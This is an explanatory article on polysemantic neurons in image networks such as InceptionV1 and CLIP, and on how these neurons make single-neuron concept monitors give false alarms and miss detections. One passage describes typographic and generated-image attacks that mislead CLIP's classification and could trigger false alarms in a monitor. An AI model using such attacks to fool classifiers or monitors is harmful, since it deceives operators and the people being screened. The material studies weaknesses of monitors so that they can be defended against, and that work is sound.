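Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two concepts share one neuron. Suppose each concept is present independently with probability p, and the neuron's value is h = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ represent the two concepts. The next layer recovers the first concept as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. This works perfectly unless both concepts are present, in which case they cancel and both outputs are zero, as if neither were present.

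Both concepts are present with probability p², so the expected squared error, summed over the two, is 2p². If the neuron stored only the first concept and the next layer always treated the second as absent, the error would be p. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. For concepts that appear in 1% of images, it reduces the error fifty-fold, from 0.01 to 0.0002. The gain depends on the ReLU, because without it a linear read-out could explain at most half of the variation in each concept, however rare the concepts were.

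Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of n numbers, each standing for the strength of one concept, through m neurons and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the concept directions, and b is a list of constants called biases. Each concept is absent with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with larger penalties for errors on more important concepts.

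When a network with two neurons was given five concepts of varying importance, the number it stored depended on how rarely the concepts appeared. When the concepts were usually present, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more concepts than it had neurons.

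The loss explains these results. When concepts are very rare, almost every non-empty input has just one active concept, at some strength between 0 and 1. In the special case where that strength is exactly 1, the loss summed over the possible inputs is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of concept i. The first sum falls when the network stores a concept well. The second grows with interference, but only with positive interference, because the ReLU turns a negative reading into the correct answer, zero. A slightly negative bias removes small positive readings as well, at the price of weakening the signal. What remains is mostly the error on inputs where several concepts are active, and rarity makes such inputs uncommon.

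Which concepts share neurons also depends on how often they occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made two concepts mutually exclusive, training tended to point them in opposite directions, while concepts that always appeared together ended up perpendicular where there was room. On this account, cars and dogs are good candidates for sharing because an ImageNet photograph seldom shows both. The network's tolerance for interference therefore depends on its training images, and may not suit a car park camera, where dogs and cars may appear together every day.

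Later layers can also combine the outputs of several neurons, which a single-neuron monitor cannot do. Black, Sharkey and colleagues, in a post on how non-linearities shape what networks represent, imagine a neuron A that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and a neuron B that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Suppose each trigger produces a value of 1, and a later car neuron adds A and B and activates only when the sum exceeds 1.5. A wheel gives 2 and activates it, while a cat ear or a dumbbell gives 1 and does not. The interference therefore doesn't stop the network from detecting the wheel, but someone watching only neuron A sees a value of 1 for a wheel, a cat ear or a clock face and cannot tell which is present.

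### Five concepts in two neurons

For example, two neurons can represent five concepts as directions of length one, arranged in a regular pentagon at angles of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. Each concept's component on neuron 1 is the cosine of its angle, and its component on neuron 2 is the sine.

| Concept, alone at full strength | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.951 |
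| 3 | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| 4 | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| 5 | 0.309 | −0.951 |

Neuron 1 can serve as a detector for concept 1, with a threshold of 0.5. When only one concept is present, at full strength, the detector makes no errors, because concept 1 produces an activation of 1 and no other concept produces more than 0.309. Someone who labelled the neuron from images of single objects would find that it responds only, or almost only, to concept 1.

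The threshold fails when concepts appear together. Concepts 2 and 5 together give 0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618, which is a false alarm. Concepts 1 and 3 together give 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, which is a miss. No other threshold fixes both errors, because it would have to lie above 0.618 and below 0.191.

How much this matters depends on how often concepts occur together. Suppose each concept is present independently with probability p, and always at full strength when present. The following rates are calculated from all 32 combinations, counting a reading of exactly 0.5 as no alarm.

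| p | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0% | 0.01% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 90.3% | 0.23% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 65.3% | 2.56% | 86.4% |

Misses grow faster than false alarms in this arrangement because either concept 3 or concept 4 is usually enough to hide concept 1, while a false alarm requires both concepts 2 and 5 to be present. Precision falls even though concept 1 becomes more common, which would otherwise raise precision.

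Neuron 2 has a different problem. Its activation is 0.588 both for concept 3 at full strength and for concept 2 at strength 0.618 (0.618 × 0.951 = 0.588), so a clear case of concept 3 cannot be distinguished from a weaker case of concept 2 using neuron 2 alone. The two cases can be distinguished using both neurons, because the full activations are (−0.809, 0.588) for concept 3 and (0.191, 0.588) for concept 2, a difference of 1 in neuron 1.

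Neither neuron alone is a usable detector for concept 3. Neuron 1 gives the same value for concepts 3 and 4, and neuron 2 responds more strongly to concept 2. But the weighted sum −0.809·h₁ + 0.588·h₂ gives 1 for concept 3 alone and at most 0.309 for any other concept alone. It detects concept 3 as well as neuron 1 detects concept 1, which is lined up with that neuron. Every other concept also has a weighted sum that detects it equally well.

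Reading the whole layer does not remove the interference. Concepts 2 and 5 together produce the activation (0.618, 0), and so does concept 1 alone at strength 0.618. Concepts 1 and 3 together produce (0.191, 0.588), and so does concept 2 alone at strength 0.618. The first activation causes neuron 1's false alarm, and the second causes its miss. In both cases, a reader who sees the whole layer can only guess which concepts are present. If concepts are rare, a single weaker concept is usually the better guess.

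The example also favors neuron 1, because concept 1 points straight along it. Rotating the whole pentagon by 36° makes neuron 1 read 0.809 for both concept 1 and concept 5. It becomes a polysemantic neuron like 4e:55, with two equally strong triggers, and its activation can't distinguish them even when only one is present. With matching changes to the weights, this network's outputs stay exactly the same.

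### What the pentagon leaves out

The pentagon network's most important omission is a non-linearity on its two neurons. It applies a ReLU only to its outputs, while most convolutional layers apply one to every neuron. If the pentagon network did the same, negative readings would become zero, and concept 4, which is negative on both neurons, would vanish. A layer of ordinary ReLU neurons must therefore arrange its concepts differently.

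Five concepts are also crowded in two dimensions, so their overlaps of 0.309 and −0.809 are far larger in magnitude than the typical 0.035 between random directions in a layer as wide as module 4e. But that layer may hold thousands of concepts, and many can be active at once. Trained pentagons also differ slightly from the drawing. Elhage and colleagues found that the trained networks had a small negative bias, which cut off interference, and longer directions, which compensated for the bias.

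Position also matters, because a convolutional layer computes the sum separately at each point of the activation map. If concepts 2 and 5 appear in opposite corners, their readings may not be added together, and the maximum over the map may stay at 0.309. If concepts 1 and 3 are far apart, the maximum may still be 1. The pentagon case fits better when objects overlap or are close together, and in deep layers, where each position depends on a large part of the image.

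Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden neurons, which makes individual neurons matter. In one network with ten concepts and five neurons, three concepts shared two neurons when each concept was present roughly 20 to 50% of the time. One concept activated both neurons, another activated only the first, and the third activated only the second. A high value on the first neuron could therefore mean either of two concepts, which could be told apart only by checking the second neuron. The same ambiguity arises here without any negative readings.

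A larger network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 concepts. When each concept was present 30% of the time, every neuron was pure. At 1%, pure and mixed neurons coexisted, and at 0.1% all neurons were highly mixed. Between these extremes, the pure neurons tended to hold the most important concepts. Many mixed neurons had a large weight for one main concept and smaller weights for others, so their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main concept. A similar neuron in an image classifier would get a clean label from its top-activating images but still respond moderately to other things, as some CLIP neurons do.

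"Important" here means useful for reducing the training error. According to Shi and colleagues, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a simpler loss and arrives at a similar division. The most important concepts get a dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between can share if their strengths are usually near zero and occasionally large. If image classifiers behave the same way, a concept that is rare and contributes little to sorting photographs into the training categories is unlikely to get its own neuron, however much an operator wants to monitor it.

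Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks. They note that their theory is consistent with InceptionV1 having a larger share of polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where concepts are more specific and so rarer. But in the toy models of *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks became more polysemantic as concepts became more frequent, and the share of pure neurons was highest when there was one neuron per concept. Neuron sharing is easy to reproduce, but the conditions that produce it depend on the task and on how training proceeds.

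### Mixed neurons without a shortage

Superposition is an explanation for polysemantic neurons, and there are others. Shi and colleagues give an example with two concepts and two neurons, where each concept could have its own. Turn the two perpendicular directions by 45°, and the neurons read

h₁ = 0.707(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = 0.707(x₁ + x₂).

Both neurons now respond to both concepts, and neuron 2's activation does not distinguish them. The directions are still perpendicular, though, so the layer has lost no information, and 0.707(h₁ + h₂) recovers x₁ exactly, whatever the value of x₂. A monitor on one neuron fails here, but a monitor on this weighted sum of both neurons makes no errors. An error-free weighted sum is not possible in the pentagon.

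*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, calls this the trivial scenario and points out that concepts have no reason to align with neurons unless the layer's architecture treats each neuron separately. Most convolutional layers do, because they apply a ReLU to each neuron. The rotation experiment on AlexNet also shows that training aligns some concepts with neurons. Rotation alone is therefore unlikely to explain all the polysemantic neurons in such networks, though it could explain some of the mixing.

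Neurons can also come to represent several concepts by accident, as the preliminary research report *Incidental polysemanticity* describes. Before training, a network's weights are random, so for each concept, some neuron responds slightly more than the rest. Training strengthens that response. If training also penalises total activation, which favours using few neurons, that neuron ends up as the only one representing the concept. Sometimes the same neuron starts with the strongest response to two concepts, such as dogs and airplanes, and ends up representing both.

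The expected number of such accidents is easy to estimate. With n concepts and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of concepts, and each pair starts out with the same leading neuron with probability 1/m. In half of these cases, the two weights have the same sign, and the resulting interference drives at least one concept off the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output separates the concepts, and both concepts stay on the neuron. That leaves about n²/(4m) mixed neurons, which for 256 concepts is about 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and about 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range of widths matched the formula well.

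The mixing in this model is fairly mild because one concept makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. An alarm for high values would respond only to the first, although it could miss that concept when both were present. The training data also never contained two concepts at once, so sharing a neuron did the network no harm. The report suggests that two concepts with the same sign could share a neuron if they occur in different contexts, which would be closer to the example of cats and cars, but its experiments do not test this. The workshop paper that followed, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, adds random noise in the neurons as another possible cause and presents the mechanism as compatible with superposition, since both can operate in one network.

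The remedy depends on why neurons mix concepts. If concepts share neurons because there are too few, a layer with one neuron per concept could in principle hold them all separately, but accidental mixing would persist. By the formula, 1,000 concepts would produce about 250 mixed neurons in a layer of 1,000 and about 25 in a layer of 10,000. Mixed neurons would become unlikely only at around a million neurons, the square of the number of concepts. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes a repair that needs fewer extra neurons, which is to duplicate the mixed neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and train briefly, in the hope that each copy takes over one concept. If the concepts are merely rotated, no extra neurons or retraining are needed, because the right weighted sums already separate them.

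Neuron labels alone cannot show why a neuron is polysemantic, since "cat or car" would fit a neuron mixed in any of these ways. Identifying the cause requires knowing the concepts' directions and whether they are perpendicular. In a trained network, those directions have to be estimated, for example with sparse autoencoders. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

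Some repairs don't require knowing why the network mixed the concepts. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Hesse and colleagues (2025) split a polysemantic channel of a convolutional network into several channels with one concept each. Their method relies on the concepts reaching the channel through different activation patterns in the layer before, much as PURE relies on different circuits. It therefore needs an earlier layer that still keeps the concepts apart, as module 4c does for cars.

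## False alarms from the neuron's other concepts

A monitor on a polysemantic neuron has only one label, so anything else that activates the neuron above the threshold produces a false alarm. The number of false alarms depends on how often the neuron's other concepts appear in the images and how often each one activates the neuron above the threshold when it appears.

### The neuron as an OR of concepts

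The formulas that Mu and Andreas fitted to neurons, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", list what activates a neuron but not how often. With those frequencies added, the formula gives a monitor's precision. Suppose every image belongs to exactly one type. Type i makes up a share bᵢ of the images, and the neuron exceeds its threshold for a share pᵢ of them. If the label names type 1, then

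precision = p₁b₁ / (p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + p₃b₃ + …).

In an invented example, a neuron labelled "cat" exceeds its threshold for 90% of cats, 60% of car fronts and 0.2% of everything else. The table shows how many alarms it would raise per 100,000 images in three settings, also invented.

| Setting | Cats | Car fronts | Alarms from cats | Alarms from car fronts | Other alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
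| No cars | 1% | 0% | 900 | 0 | 198 | 82% |
| Some cars | 1% | 5% | 900 | 3,000 | 188 | 22% |
| Street images | 0.2% | 40% | 180 | 24,000 | 120 | 0.7% |

Every row uses the same neuron, threshold and 90% hit rate, so precision falls from 82% to below 1% only because the images differ. The rarity of cats in the street explains only part of the fall, since precision would still be about 47% with 0.2% cats and no cars. Car fronts can cause many false alarms even when they are uncommon. With cats in 1% of the images, half of all alarms are false once car fronts appear in about 1.2%.

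The earlier arithmetic for the airplane detector treated the false-positive rate as a fixed number. For a polysemantic neuron, it is an average over everything that lacks the labelled concept:

f = (p₂b₂ + p₃b₃ + …) / (1 − b₁).

The false alarm rate is 0.2%, 3.2% and 24% in the three settings. An operator who validated the monitor on images without cars would have correctly measured 0.2%, but that figure would have been useless for predicting false alarms on the street. A larger validation set of the same kind would only have made the 0.2% more precise.

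Rates measured separately for each concept carry over better, because the operator can combine them with new frequencies in the formula. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked two concepts suggested by the top-activating images of a ResNet-18 neuron. The activation rate was 0.98 for a curly, dense coat and 0.26 for small, round whiskers. They take the lower rate as a sign that "whiskers" may be a wrong label, but whiskers could still cause false alarms in a monitor labelled "curly coat". If images of each concept raised the alarm at these rates, and whisker images were four times as common as curly-coat images, whiskers would cause slightly more alarms than curly coats.

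Real photographs can show a cat and a car together, but the table excludes such images. If the two appeared independently in the street images, precision would be about 0.8% instead of 0.7%. A car would trigger some of the extra correct alarms, in pictures that happened to include a cat. The OR model also leaves out negative interference, which allowed one concept to hide another in the pentagon example.

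### Measured rates on two sets of images

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured how much neurons' false-positive rates differ between two sets of images. They used the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet50V2 trained to classify scenes from ADE20K, an annotated collection of scene photographs. For each labelled neuron, they counted how many images without the labelled concept activated it. The first set came from web searches for the other neurons' labels. The second was 1,050 ADE20K images, for which paid online workers had filled in missing annotations. In the rates below, a neuron counts as activated when it exceeds 20% of its highest recorded activation.

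| Label | False-positive rate, web images | False-positive rate, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| Building and dome | 45.1% | 5.9% |
| Central reservation | 58.0% | 34.3% |
| Crosswalk | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| Buffet | 12.4% | 25.8% |

The rate for "building and dome" fell to about an eighth, while the rates for "crosswalk" and "buffet" more than doubled. Several of the web searches were for other kinds of building, such as skyscrapers, which may be why the first neuron did so badly on those images.

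Dalal and colleagues conclude that error rates from web images hold or improve on ADE20K, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. At the 20% threshold, the rate was significantly lower on ADE20K for 15 of 33 labels, and the follow-up test that supports the general conclusion used only labels that had already passed the first test. For buffets, ADE20K produced twice as many false positives as an operator would have expected from the web figure.

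The share of detections that are wrong depends on how common buffets are, but the paper also treats the false-positive rate as this share, which would mean that at most about 12% of the buffet neuron's detections are wrong. The neuron was active at all for 83.6% of buffet images, so its hit rate at the higher detection threshold cannot exceed that. If 1% of images show a buffet, at least 93% of the detections are false.

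A neuron's label can depend on the images used to assign it. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) ran Network Dissection with two annotated datasets, ADE20K and Pascal, and compared the labels for 123 neurons that responded strongly to some concept in each. For 69 of them, the two labels named very different things. Only 7 of the 69 passed the detection threshold for both concepts, so polysemanticity doesn't explain most of the mismatches. When a monitor fails on new images, the cause may therefore be a label that was poor from the start rather than a second concept in the neuron.

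### Labelling images by activation level

The OR model gives each concept a single rate, but that rate depends on the threshold. To choose a threshold sensibly, an operator needs to know what activates the neuron at each level.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues developed a method for this in *Curve Detectors* (2020) and used it for the blind sorting of more than 800 images described earlier. Goh and colleagues later applied it to CLIP. The researchers divide the neuron's range of pre-ReLU values, from most negative to most positive, into bins of equal width and collect the same number of images for each bin. Filling the top bins requires running millions of images through the network because very strong activations are so rare. A person then sorts the images into categories without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron, since someone who knew that an image had scored high might look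 harder for the expected concept. Finally, the researchers match the categories to the activations to find how much of each bin belongs to each category.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" sorts about 650 images for the Donald Trump neuron in CLIP. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump. At lower activations, other people appear. The paper also compares how strongly the neuron responded to web photographs of eleven public figures, each giving a speech at a microphone. Mike Pence and Steve Bannon both activated it less than Trump did.

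The neuron responds to images of Trump himself, but also to caricatures, effigies and hats with his campaign slogan. An alarm for a hat is false if the operator wants to find only images that show Trump, but not if the operator wants to find anything related to him.

Goh and colleagues, who sorted more than 400 images for the second neuron, call it the East Africa neuron, although the country name that activates it most is Ghana, which is in West Africa. The neuron responds most strongly to flags and country names, and also strongly to maps, television networks and phone companies. At medium levels, which are far more common, it responds mostly to people's ethnicity. Goh and colleagues suggest that this is because every photograph of a person contains some weak evidence about where it was taken, while a flag is rare but strong evidence.

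Someone who labelled this neuron from its top images might use it to find pictures of East African countries. With a medium threshold, the monitor would mostly raise alarms for pictures of Black people, wherever the pictures were taken.

### What a higher threshold can fix

For both neurons, raising the threshold removes many of the unwanted images, because the labelled concept activates the neuron more strongly than its other concepts do. The charts by activation level make this filtering look easier than it is, since every bin holds the same number of images, while real activations are concentrated at the low end.

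Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 95% of images that activate the neuron above 30 standard deviations show Trump, compared with 40% of those between 20 and 30, and that the lower band contains fifty times as many images. For every 100 images in the upper band, the lower band has 5,000. A threshold of 30 gives 95 correct alarms out of 100. A threshold of 20 gives 95 + 2,000 = 2,095 correct alarms out of 5,100, a precision of 41%. Averaging the percentages for the two bands on the chart would give about 68%, which is too high because it ignores how many more images are in the lower band.

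Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 increases precision from 41% to 95%, but it also discards 2,000 of the 2,095 correct alarms. With a high threshold, the Africa neuron would detect flags and place names but miss most ordinary photographs from the region.

It is hard to measure how many true cases a neuron misses. Goh and colleagues note that their charts show a neuron's precision but not its recall. For the curve detector, Cammarata and colleagues chose not to give a precision-recall curve. Most of the images that their labeller called curves came from the weak or inactive range, because that range contains nearly all images. A small rate of labelling errors there would swamp the count of true misses.

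Raising the threshold reduces false alarms only if the labelled concept produces the neuron's highest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, charted the activations of neuron 136 in a ResNet-50, using ImageNet's class labels instead of a human sorter. Snowmobiles, skis and sleds dominate its highest activations, and dog-like animals dominate its lower ones. A higher threshold would therefore remove the dogs from a "snow sports" alarm, but a "dog" alarm would lose the dogs first and keep the skiers. Limiting the "dog" alarm to a middle band of activations would exclude the skiing pictures with the highest activations but still include any weaker ones within the band.

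In the same work, Oikarinen and Weng silenced the neurons of ResNet-50 one at a time and measured the effect on the network's predictions for 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth accounted for about 31%. Weaker activations therefore also affect the network's predictions. A monitor with a very high threshold may be precise, but it misses most of what the neuron contributes.

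Lowering the threshold brings in more concepts. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided the activations of neurons in a ResNet-18 into five ranges and fitted a separate formula to each. For one neuron, the formulas for different ranges included windmills, closets and amusement parks. They inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% polysemantic over the full range, whereas Mu and Andreas had found 31% by looking only at the highest activations.

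The 85% comes from a strict test, which La Rosa and colleagues call subjective, in which a neuron passes only if the formulas for all its ranges are related. For 93% of the neurons, the formula for the lowest range was a mixture of colours and very general concepts, like those the method returns for untrained networks. Alarms at that level come from images in general and don't reveal another concept. The comparison still shows that a label based on the top 0.5% of activations is a poor guide to what a lower threshold will let through.

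*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), an earlier labelling method by Oikarinen and Weng, shows the same pattern when images are ranked by activation. Its descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things. The paper notes that this is partly expected, because the image collection has few examples of each complex concept. ImageNet's validation set, for instance, has 50 images per category, so the top 0.1% of its 50,000 images could all come from one category, while the top 1% must include at least ten. Even a perfect detector for one category would therefore have other images in its top 1%. For a monitor, it matters whether those other images activate the neuron nearly as strongly as the right ones, and a ranking doesn't show this.

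### When both concepts activate the neuron equally

Raising the threshold improves precision by cutting alarms from the other concepts faster than alarms from the labelled one. For two concepts, ignoring everything else,

precision = b₁ / (b₁ + r·b₂), where r = p₂/p₁.

The threshold affects this only through r. With 1% cats and 5% car fronts, r is 60/90, or two thirds. If a higher threshold cut the rates to 45% for cats and 3% for car fronts, r would fall to one fifteenth and precision would rise to 75%, but the neuron would lose half its hits. If strong activations are equally typical of both, however, a higher threshold cuts both rates in the same proportion and r stays at two thirds. Removing every alarm from other images would then raise precision only from 22% to 23%, and raising the threshold further would lose more hits without improving precision.

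4e:55 seems closer to this second case than to the Trump neuron, because its synthesised images include both a coherent cat's head and the chrome and corners of a car. But feature visualization doesn't give the distribution of its activations on real cats and cars, so r could still change somewhat with the threshold.

Sen Sarma and colleagues measured a neuron in their InceptionV3 network that comes close to the second case. It is labelled "cars", and 97.5% of car images in the larger test activated it. In the smaller statistical test, its average activation was 1.66 for cars and 1.59 for images retrieved for other labels, and the two sets did not differ significantly. The median for the other images was only 1.03, so some of them must have activated the neuron very strongly to raise the average. A higher threshold would keep those images and lose many of the cars. The neuron labelled "crosswalk"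 in the same layer had medians of 3.20 for crosswalks and 0.00 for other images, which leaves plenty of room for a threshold between them.

### False alarms from written words

Because CLIP can recognize written words, a word in a picture may activate a neuron as if the thing it names were there. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, which announced the research on CLIP, describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and also to a row of three dollar signs. Goh and colleagues mention another neuron that responds to waste containers, necklaces and the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage".

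A monitor for waste containers on this neuron could go off for a council notice about rubbish collection that shows no container. Whether that counts as a false alarm again depends on the operator's purpose. A platform looking for any reference to a subject may welcome it, but someone counting objects in photographs will not. In the OR model, written words are one more type of image. They are rare in wildlife camera pictures and common in social media screenshots.

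Goh and colleagues pasted text eight times, at fixed positions, onto 1,000 ImageNet images, then classified the images with linear probes trained on CLIP's neurons. The word "trash" covered under 8% of the pixels and changed 95.4% of the classifications to "waste container". Dollar signs changed 36.4% to "piggy bank". These figures describe the final classification, so they are not false-positive rates for a monitor on one neuron. However, the researchers found both attacks by looking for neurons that were sensitive to text, and OpenAI attributes the piggy-bank errors to the finance neuron's response.

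People can also cause false alarms on purpose with handwritten text or, if a neuron responds to several visual concepts, with images that contain no writing. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, used text descriptions of CLIP's neurons to find concepts that share a neuron, such as ships and cars. They then misled CLIP with generated images containing concepts that it wrongly connects with another class. They targeted CLIP's classification, but an attacker who knew a monitored neuron's other concepts could trigger many false alarms in the same way. Frequencies measured on ordinary images would then be a poor guide to the monitor's precision.

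### When the errors fall on one group of people

Goh and colleagues found a neuron in CLIP that responds to images of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". A platform that labelled this neuron "terrorism" and used it to select posts for review could wrongly flag a picture of a mosque's noticeboard.

An overall false-positive rate can hide this. Nobody has published the neuron's rates for the two groups of words, so the following numbers are invented. Of 100,000 images, 10 promote terrorism and 2,000 contain Muslim religious words. The neuron exceeds its threshold for 9 of the 10, for half of the 2,000 and for 0.1% of the rest. That makes 1,098 false alarms and an overall false-positive rate of 1.1%, which might look acceptable. But 1,000 of those false alarms come from the 2% of images with Muslim religious words, each of which is 500 times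 as likely to raise a false alarm as any other harmless image.

OpenAI reports other neurons of this kind, including an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America and one that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. False alarms from these neurons can insult people or place them under suspicion, and they affect the same people every time, whereas a false alarm from neuron 4e:55 wastes a reviewer's time on a car.

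One could reply that these neurons are not polysemantic. CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the internet, where people often mention Islam and terrorism together, so the neuron may have learned a prejudice instead of combining two unrelated concepts. Goh and colleagues compare many of CLIP's neurons to topics, which cover a subject and whatever people tend to mention with it. On that view, Mike Pence belongs to the Trump neuron's topic, and neuron 136 may respond to snow and dogs because of sled dogs.

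The reply is probably right that several of these neurons learned an association from their training data, and such neurons don't support the idea that networks mix concepts because they have too few neurons. But this makes no difference to the false alarms. The formula for precision contains only frequencies and activation rates, and a terrorism alarm set off by a noticeboard is false regardless of why the neuron responds to noticeboards.

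The cause affects how easily an operator can foresee the errors. Someone who thinks about what people post online might guess that a "terrorism" neuron would respond to Islam, and could test for this before using the monitor. But the label "cat" gives an operator no reason to test the neuron on images of cars.

Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's full set of neuron activations for images of different words, after subtracting the average over 10,000 English words. Among words that do not contain "terror", "Muslims" was closest to "terrorist", with a cosine of 0.52. The association therefore extends well beyond one neuron. Even a monitor that read the whole layer along the direction for "terrorist" would respond to "Muslims" at about half strength, unless its weights were chosen specifically to cancel the overlap.

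## Missed detections when a concept is spread over several neurons

A single-neuron monitor misses a concept when the neuron's activation stays below the threshold for an image that contains it. Sometimes this happens because the whole network has failed to register the concept, and monitoring a different neuron would not help. Goh and colleagues found a "positivity" neuron in CLIP that responds to images of the words "Thank You", "Merci" and "Danke". However, they found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning, so a monitor on any CLIP neuron would probably miss a thank-you note in Japanese.

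In other cases, the layer encodes the information but the monitored neuron's activation doesn't reflect it. This can happen in at least five ways, and more than one can affect the same neuron.

### Concepts without a neuron of their own

CLIP has neurons for Donald Trump and Spider-Man, but according to Goh and colleagues it recognises the vast majority of people through combinations of neurons. The Trump neuron, for instance, contributes to recognising Mike Pence. The people who have their own neuron vary between CLIP models, and Trump is the only person for whom the researchers found one in every model.

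They also studied how CLIP represents emotions. A sentence such as "I am feeling jealous" corresponds approximately to a set of weights on the image neurons. A large positive weight means that activity in the neuron makes the image a better match for the sentence. The researchers looked for the few neurons that best distinguish each emotion from the others. For jealousy, these were a neuron for success and one for grumpiness. For surprise, they were neurons for celebration and shock. For some neurons, representing an emotion is only a secondary role. A neuron that responds mainly to jail and imprisonment helps represent "persecuted", and one that responds most strongly to question marks helps represent "curious".

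An operator looking for pictures of persecuted people might choose the jail neuron as the closest match. A photograph of a family fleeing their village might not activate this neuron, even if CLIP as a whole matched the picture with "persecuted". The neuron would also raise false alarms for ordinary pictures of prisons. Goh and colleagues checked their published emotion combinations by artificially raising the top neuron's activation, which raised the score for the emotion word. They did not measure how often the jail neuron responds to photographs of persecuted people.

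A monitor can miss a concept in a single neuron but detect it reliably by combining several. Suppose the concept adds 0.5 to each of four neurons, whose values otherwise vary randomly and independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. On one neuron, a threshold of 0.58 gives a false-positive rate of 1% and a hit rate of 37%. If the monitor instead adds the four values and halves the total, the concept contributes 1 and the standard deviation stays at 0.25. The same threshold then gives the same false-positive rate and a hit rate of 95%. Real neurons don't vary independently, so the gain would usually be smaller. *NeurFlow* (2025), a method for grouping neurons that respond to similar things, is based on the hypothesis that image networks process concepts through groups of neurons because single neurons are too ambiguous.

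### More specific neurons that respond instead

Even when a concept has its own neuron, that neuron may be inactive for some of the clearest examples. CLIP has neurons for regions of different sizes, such as the northern hemisphere, the United States and the US West Coast. Goh and colleagues noticed that the neuron for a larger region often doesn't respond when an image points to one smaller region within it. The United States neuron is generally inactive for the names of American cities, while more specific neurons, such as the West Coast neuron, respond. A monitor on the United States neuron could therefore miss a road sign for Los Angeles.

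The Europe neuron, by contrast, responds to the names of European cities, so an operator has to test each neuron. The results may not carry over to another model. Some CLIP models have no neuron for the United Kingdom, and in those the Europe neuron seems to cover it.

Sparse autoencoders can produce a similar pattern. In a toy model with artificial data, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that a standard autoencoder's general feature was inactive whenever one of its more specific features was active. The usual explanation is that training penalises active features, so the penalty is lower if the specific feature also carries the general information and the general feature stays inactive. The paper's modified autoencoder kept the general feature active.

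*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) looked for concept hierarchies in CLIP and DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. On average, general and specific features grew stronger together, but in a substantial number of groups the general feature weakened as the specific ones strengthened. This result is only loosely comparable to the United States neuron, because many of the supposedly general features were more specific than the features beneath them.

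An operator could raise an alarm when the United States neuron or any of the more specific neurons is active. This requires finding all the specific neurons, and each one adds false alarms.

### Neurons that cover only some appearances

A neuron may also respond to a concept in one form but not another. Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's Spider-Man neuron with neuron 483 in InceptionV1, which detects people. Neuron 483 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them, so a monitor on it would detect people in security footage but miss them in comics.

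Each curve detector in InceptionV1 covers only one orientation, so a monitor on one of them misses most curves. Monitoring the whole family solves most of this problem, but *Curve Detectors* shows two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of angles that the family covers well. The layer also contains "double curve" detectors, which partly explain these gaps.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. This revealed additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the family already found among individual neurons. The layer therefore held information about these curves that researchers had missed when they examined its neurons one at a time.

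A neuron can also miss a case that looks almost identical to one it detects. *Curve Detectors* reports that barely visible changes to the angle or curvature of artificial curves sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations. It reports the same fragility in other families of neurons.

### Inhibition by another concept

In the pentagon example, one concept cancelled the signal of another because the two had to share neurons. Trained networks also use negative weights to tell concepts apart, as in the mutually inhibiting dog-head pathways that Olah and colleagues traced. If two dogs face each other at close range, each head could reduce the response to the other in the neurons specific to heads facing one direction. A monitor for dog heads in general would be safer on the later neurons that combine the pathways.

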